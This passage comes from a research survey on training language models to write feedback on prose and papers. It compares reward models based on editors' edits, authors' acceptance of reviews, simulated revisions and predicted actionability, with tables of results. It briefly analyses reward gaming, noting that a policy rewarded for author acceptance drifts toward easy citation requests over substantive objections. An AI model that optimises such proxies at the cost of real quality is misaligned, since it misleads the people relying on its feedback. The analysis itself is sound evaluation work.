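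In each pair, the edited paragraph is the winner and the original is the loser. Both have the same subject and most of the same wording, so the pair isolates the editor's changes, much as the rewritten counterexamples did in the tests of reward models.

The best of these models averaged 74.3% accuracy on a benchmark of 4,729 judgements from five sources. The table compares its percentage of correct choices with those of OpenAI's o3, a general reasoning model, and Pangram, a commercial detector of AI text.

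| Pairs | Number | Trained on edits | o3 | AI detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known authors and AI imitations | 1,120 | 99.8 | 67.7 | 100.0 |
| Magazine stories and AI versions | 144 | 80.6 | 85.4 | 72.6 |
| AI paragraphs and edited versions | 1,206 | 72.6 | 41.4 | 56.5 |
| Well-known authors and writing students | 300 | 67.3 | 67.5 | 47.3 |
| Crowd votes on AI writing | 1,959 | 51.0 | 59.6 | 48.4 |
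| Average of the five | | 74.3 | 64.3 | 65.0 |

The overall average overstates how well the model trained on edits judges quality. A detector that doesn't measure quality gets every pair in the first set right, so recognising AI prose is enough there. Without that set, the model averages 67.9% and o3 averages 63.5%, which cuts the model's lead from ten points to about four. The third set also comes from the same collection as the training data. On the pairs in which people wrote both texts, the model did no better than o3.

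The model did no better than guessing on crowd votes. This may be because the votes are noisy, but it also fits the earlier experiment in which writers and general readers preferred different passages.

Chakrabarty and colleagues then tested the reward model on new texts. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B wrote 100 drafts of fiction, non-fiction and marketing copy, and versions of the two models fine-tuned for editing produced 20 revisions of each draft. The researchers discarded any revision that scored below its draft. Nine professional writers, three to a set, ranked the draft, a random remaining revision and the top-scoring revision. The average rank, where 1 is best, was 2.26 for drafts, 2.09 for random revisions and 1.58 for top-scoring revisions, so most of the improvement came from choosing the top-scoring revision.

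The writers agreed with the reward model's preference 66% of the time, and 72.2% of the time when the two scores were more than a point apart. For an individual writer, agreement rose from 55% when the gap was half a point or less to 80% when it was above three points, so the size of the gap helps predict agreement. But picking the best of 20 is mild optimisation, and the researchers didn't train a policy against the reward.

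The researchers acknowledge that they had trained the reward model only on AI paragraphs with corrections, so it hadn't learned to reward human writing that was better than a corrected AI paragraph. They added 100 paragraphs by five award-winning authors, each scored 10, and 80 published paragraphs by writing students, each scored 7.5. The retrained model gave award-winning authors a median score of 8.9 and language models between 4.8 and 6.6 when the prompts gave little detail. This is weak evidence about quality, because the added scores reflect the writers' standing rather than anyone's reading of the paragraphs, and the same five authors contributed to the test set.

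Taste is also a problem, because the editors and the nine judges came from similar graduate writing programmes. The 66% therefore shows that the model learned standards common in those programmes, and writers with other training might have left the heartbeat in.

Edits also record only what the editor had the knowledge and time to change. A good copy-editor would cut "I enjoyed reading it" from the warm review and tighten the rest, but only someone who had studied the paper could add that it lacks a control. A reward model trained on the copy-editor's version would learn to score leaner reviews higher, even if they still don't mention the missing control.

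### What authors accept and act on

Mun and colleagues take their reward signal from authors' replies to reviewers. GPT-4.1 split the reviews of about 19,000 ICLR papers into single comments and matched each with the authors' response. A comment counts as successful if the authors agreed with it and either promised a revision or deferred the matter to future work. This is close to asking authors which comments led them to change the paper. But promising a revision is easier than making one, and "we leave this to future work" can be a polite refusal.

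They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on successful comments, then trained it with DPO. Some preference pairs contrasted feedback that authors had mostly accepted with feedback they had disputed more often. Others contrasted good comments with versions that GPT-5 mini had made worse on one of Steiss and colleagues' five criteria, for instance by making them vague or inaccurate.

The two stages improved different measures. Predicted success is the share of comments that pass a quality filter and that another model predicts authors will accept and act on. The other measure is an F1 score for matching concerns that at least two human reviewers raised and the authors accepted and acted on.

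| Model | Predicted success | Match with shared concerns (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 8.0% | 0.068 |
| After fine-tuning | 9.2% | 0.108 |
| After fine-tuning and DPO | 14.7% | 0.087 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 37.9% | 0.131 |
| GPT-5.2 | 45.8% | 0.130 |

Predicted success is the weaker measure. The model that predicts authors' agreement was right on 71.7% of test comments, but authors had accepted 86.4% of them, so always predicting agreement would have been right more often. Mun and colleagues suspect that the model predicts agreement with generic comments too readily, which would make the measure depend heavily on the filter. The filter scores accuracy, grounding in the paper, tone and prioritisation, and DPO had trained the policy on pairs that differed in much the same qualities. Some of the rise from 9.2% to 14.7% may therefore reflect overlap between the training and the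 test.

The measure of how well reviews match shared concerns is more independent of the training, but it doesn't count valid objections that every human reviewer missed. It also favours fine-tuning, because fine-tuning directly imitates human reviewers. Even so, the DPO result is disappointing, because on papers from 2020 to 2025 the DPO version matched shared concerns slightly less well than the model did before any training. Its overall gain came from the 2026 papers.

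Thirteen authors, mostly doctoral students, also judged comments on their own papers. They weren't trying to win over a reviewer, so they had less reason to be agreeable than authors replying during peer review.

| Model | Authors agreed | Would act on it | Specificity (1–5) | Helpfulness (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 41.5% | 32.3% | 2.89 | 2.25 |
| After fine-tuning and DPO | 58.1% | 40.3% | 3.50 | 2.77 |
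| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.3% | 56.9% | 4.42 | 3.40 |

With about 65 comments per model, the differences between the trained and untrained versions were statistically clear for specificity and helpfulness, but not for agreement or action. The study left out the version with fine-tuning alone, so it can't show whether DPO made the feedback better or worse.

A policy trained on authors' replies could also learn to request easy changes. Suppose authors accept 95% of requests for a citation and 60% of objections like the missing control. A reward for acceptance would favour the citation request, although only the control could change the paper's conclusion. Multiplying acceptance by an expert's rating of the issue's importance would correct this if the expert rated the control at least 1.6 times as important as the citation.

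Mun and colleagues' breakdown by topic shows signs of this bias. Among successful comments that human reviewers hadn't also made, those about missing citations rose to almost eight times their original rate after DPO, and requests for experiments on more datasets nearly tripled. Successful comments about the paper's novelty disappeared. One would expect this if authors agree to easy requests and defend their originality. However, the breakdown covers only comments that passed the success test, so the policy may still raise doubts about novelty that fail the test. Mun and colleagues acknowledge that time pressure and the incentives of a rebuttal shape authors' replies.

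### Simulated revisions and forecasts of them

Replies to old reviews can't show how someone would respond to a comment the policy has just written, so one early solution was to simulate the response. In *Closing the Loop*, Nair, Tan and colleagues (2024) collected 363 economics essays from a university course, each with three reviews by fellow students and a revised version. They fine-tuned one Llama 3 8B model to write feedback and another to revise essays as a student would. For each essay, the first model wrote several pieces of feedback, the second produced a revision from each, and GPT-4 graded the revisions by the course's rubric. The feedback that led to the best and worst revisions became a preference pair for DPO, and the researchers repeated the cycle three times.

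Praise became rarer over the rounds, and proposed solutions generally became more common, although the reward included no term for either. A compliment gives the simulated student nothing to change, so it can't raise the revised essay's grade. The warm review would earn almost nothing under this reward. Neither set of criterion weights in Taechoyotin and Acuna's experiment had that effect.

The gain in essay quality was small. In tests with a different simulated student, revisions based on the best trained version's feedback averaged 80.0 out of 100, compared with 79.4 for the starting model, which had only imitated students' reviews, and 77.0 for GPT-4. The best version was one of nine, and most of the others did no better than the starting model.

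Simulated students were also a poor match for real ones. In ten essays that an annotator checked by hand, real students made an average of 4.5 changes that the feedback had asked for and 1.4 that it hadn't. The simulator used in training made between 1.1 and 3.6 requested changes and between 1.3 and 4.1 unrequested ones, depending on how much randomness the researchers allowed. If an unrequested change improves the essay, the feedback is still rewarded for it. When the simulator made few edits, the policy learned to offer more solutions and more local corrections.

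Even with a perfect simulator, the reward would measure whether feedback improves essays, not whether it teaches people to write. GPT-4 scored feedback on how well it encouraged students to work things out themselves. It gave its own feedback 80.0 out of 100 and the starting model's 67.8, yet the starting model's feedback led to better revisions. Nair and colleagues suggest that the starting model's feedback was more explicit, which would explain both its lower score and the better revisions.

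*AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026) reports a randomised trial with students in a large undergraduate course, and its criteria for feedback include whether it promotes independent learning. A trial is a much better test of feedback than a simulation, but it is far too slow to score every text during training. According to *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth, 2026), Wang and Liu (2025) kept revision outcomes in the reward and used PPO to balance them against specificity and actionability.

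Stahl and her co-authors use people's predictions of whether feedback would improve a story, rather than simulating the revision as Nair and colleagues did. They started from 1,920 pieces of feedback on short stories. Raters had judged whether each piece identified the story's biggest problem, whether it was valid and specific to the story, and whether following it would improve the story, which Stahl and her co-authors call actionability. The researchers fitted a scorer to each of the three sets of judgments and used the average score to train Gemma 2 9B and two other small models with GRPO.

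Five people with writing or editing experience then rated 600 texts on a scale from 1 to 5. Overall constructiveness was 3.55 for Gemma before training, 3.69 after training on all three scores, and 4.01 after training on actionability alone. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 3.19. The raters also judged the version trained only on actionability best at identifying the main problem, even though its reward did not measure that.

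Adding an important criterion can make a reward worse when the scorer measures it badly, which probably explains the weaker result with all three scorers. The scorer for the biggest problem had a correlation of 0.54 with people's ratings, compared with 0.65 for actionability and 0.87 for specificity. A policy trained on that scorer alone reached a score of 0.97 out of 1, but language-model judges ranked the policy last of eight versions on two of the three story collections.

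Stahl and colleagues acknowledge that their reward has no separate check on accuracy. They point out that raters gave the lowest overall score to only 2.8% of the feedback from their approach, but an overall score doesn't measure how often the feedback misread the story. Leaving out an accuracy check would be riskier for research papers, where a suggestion can be easy to follow and still wrong. In Ma and colleagues' blind test, 18% of GPT-5.1's actionable responses contained a scientifically invalid recommendation. The figure for their own model was 20% after fine-tuning and 10% after training with rubrics that set the reward to zero for invented content.
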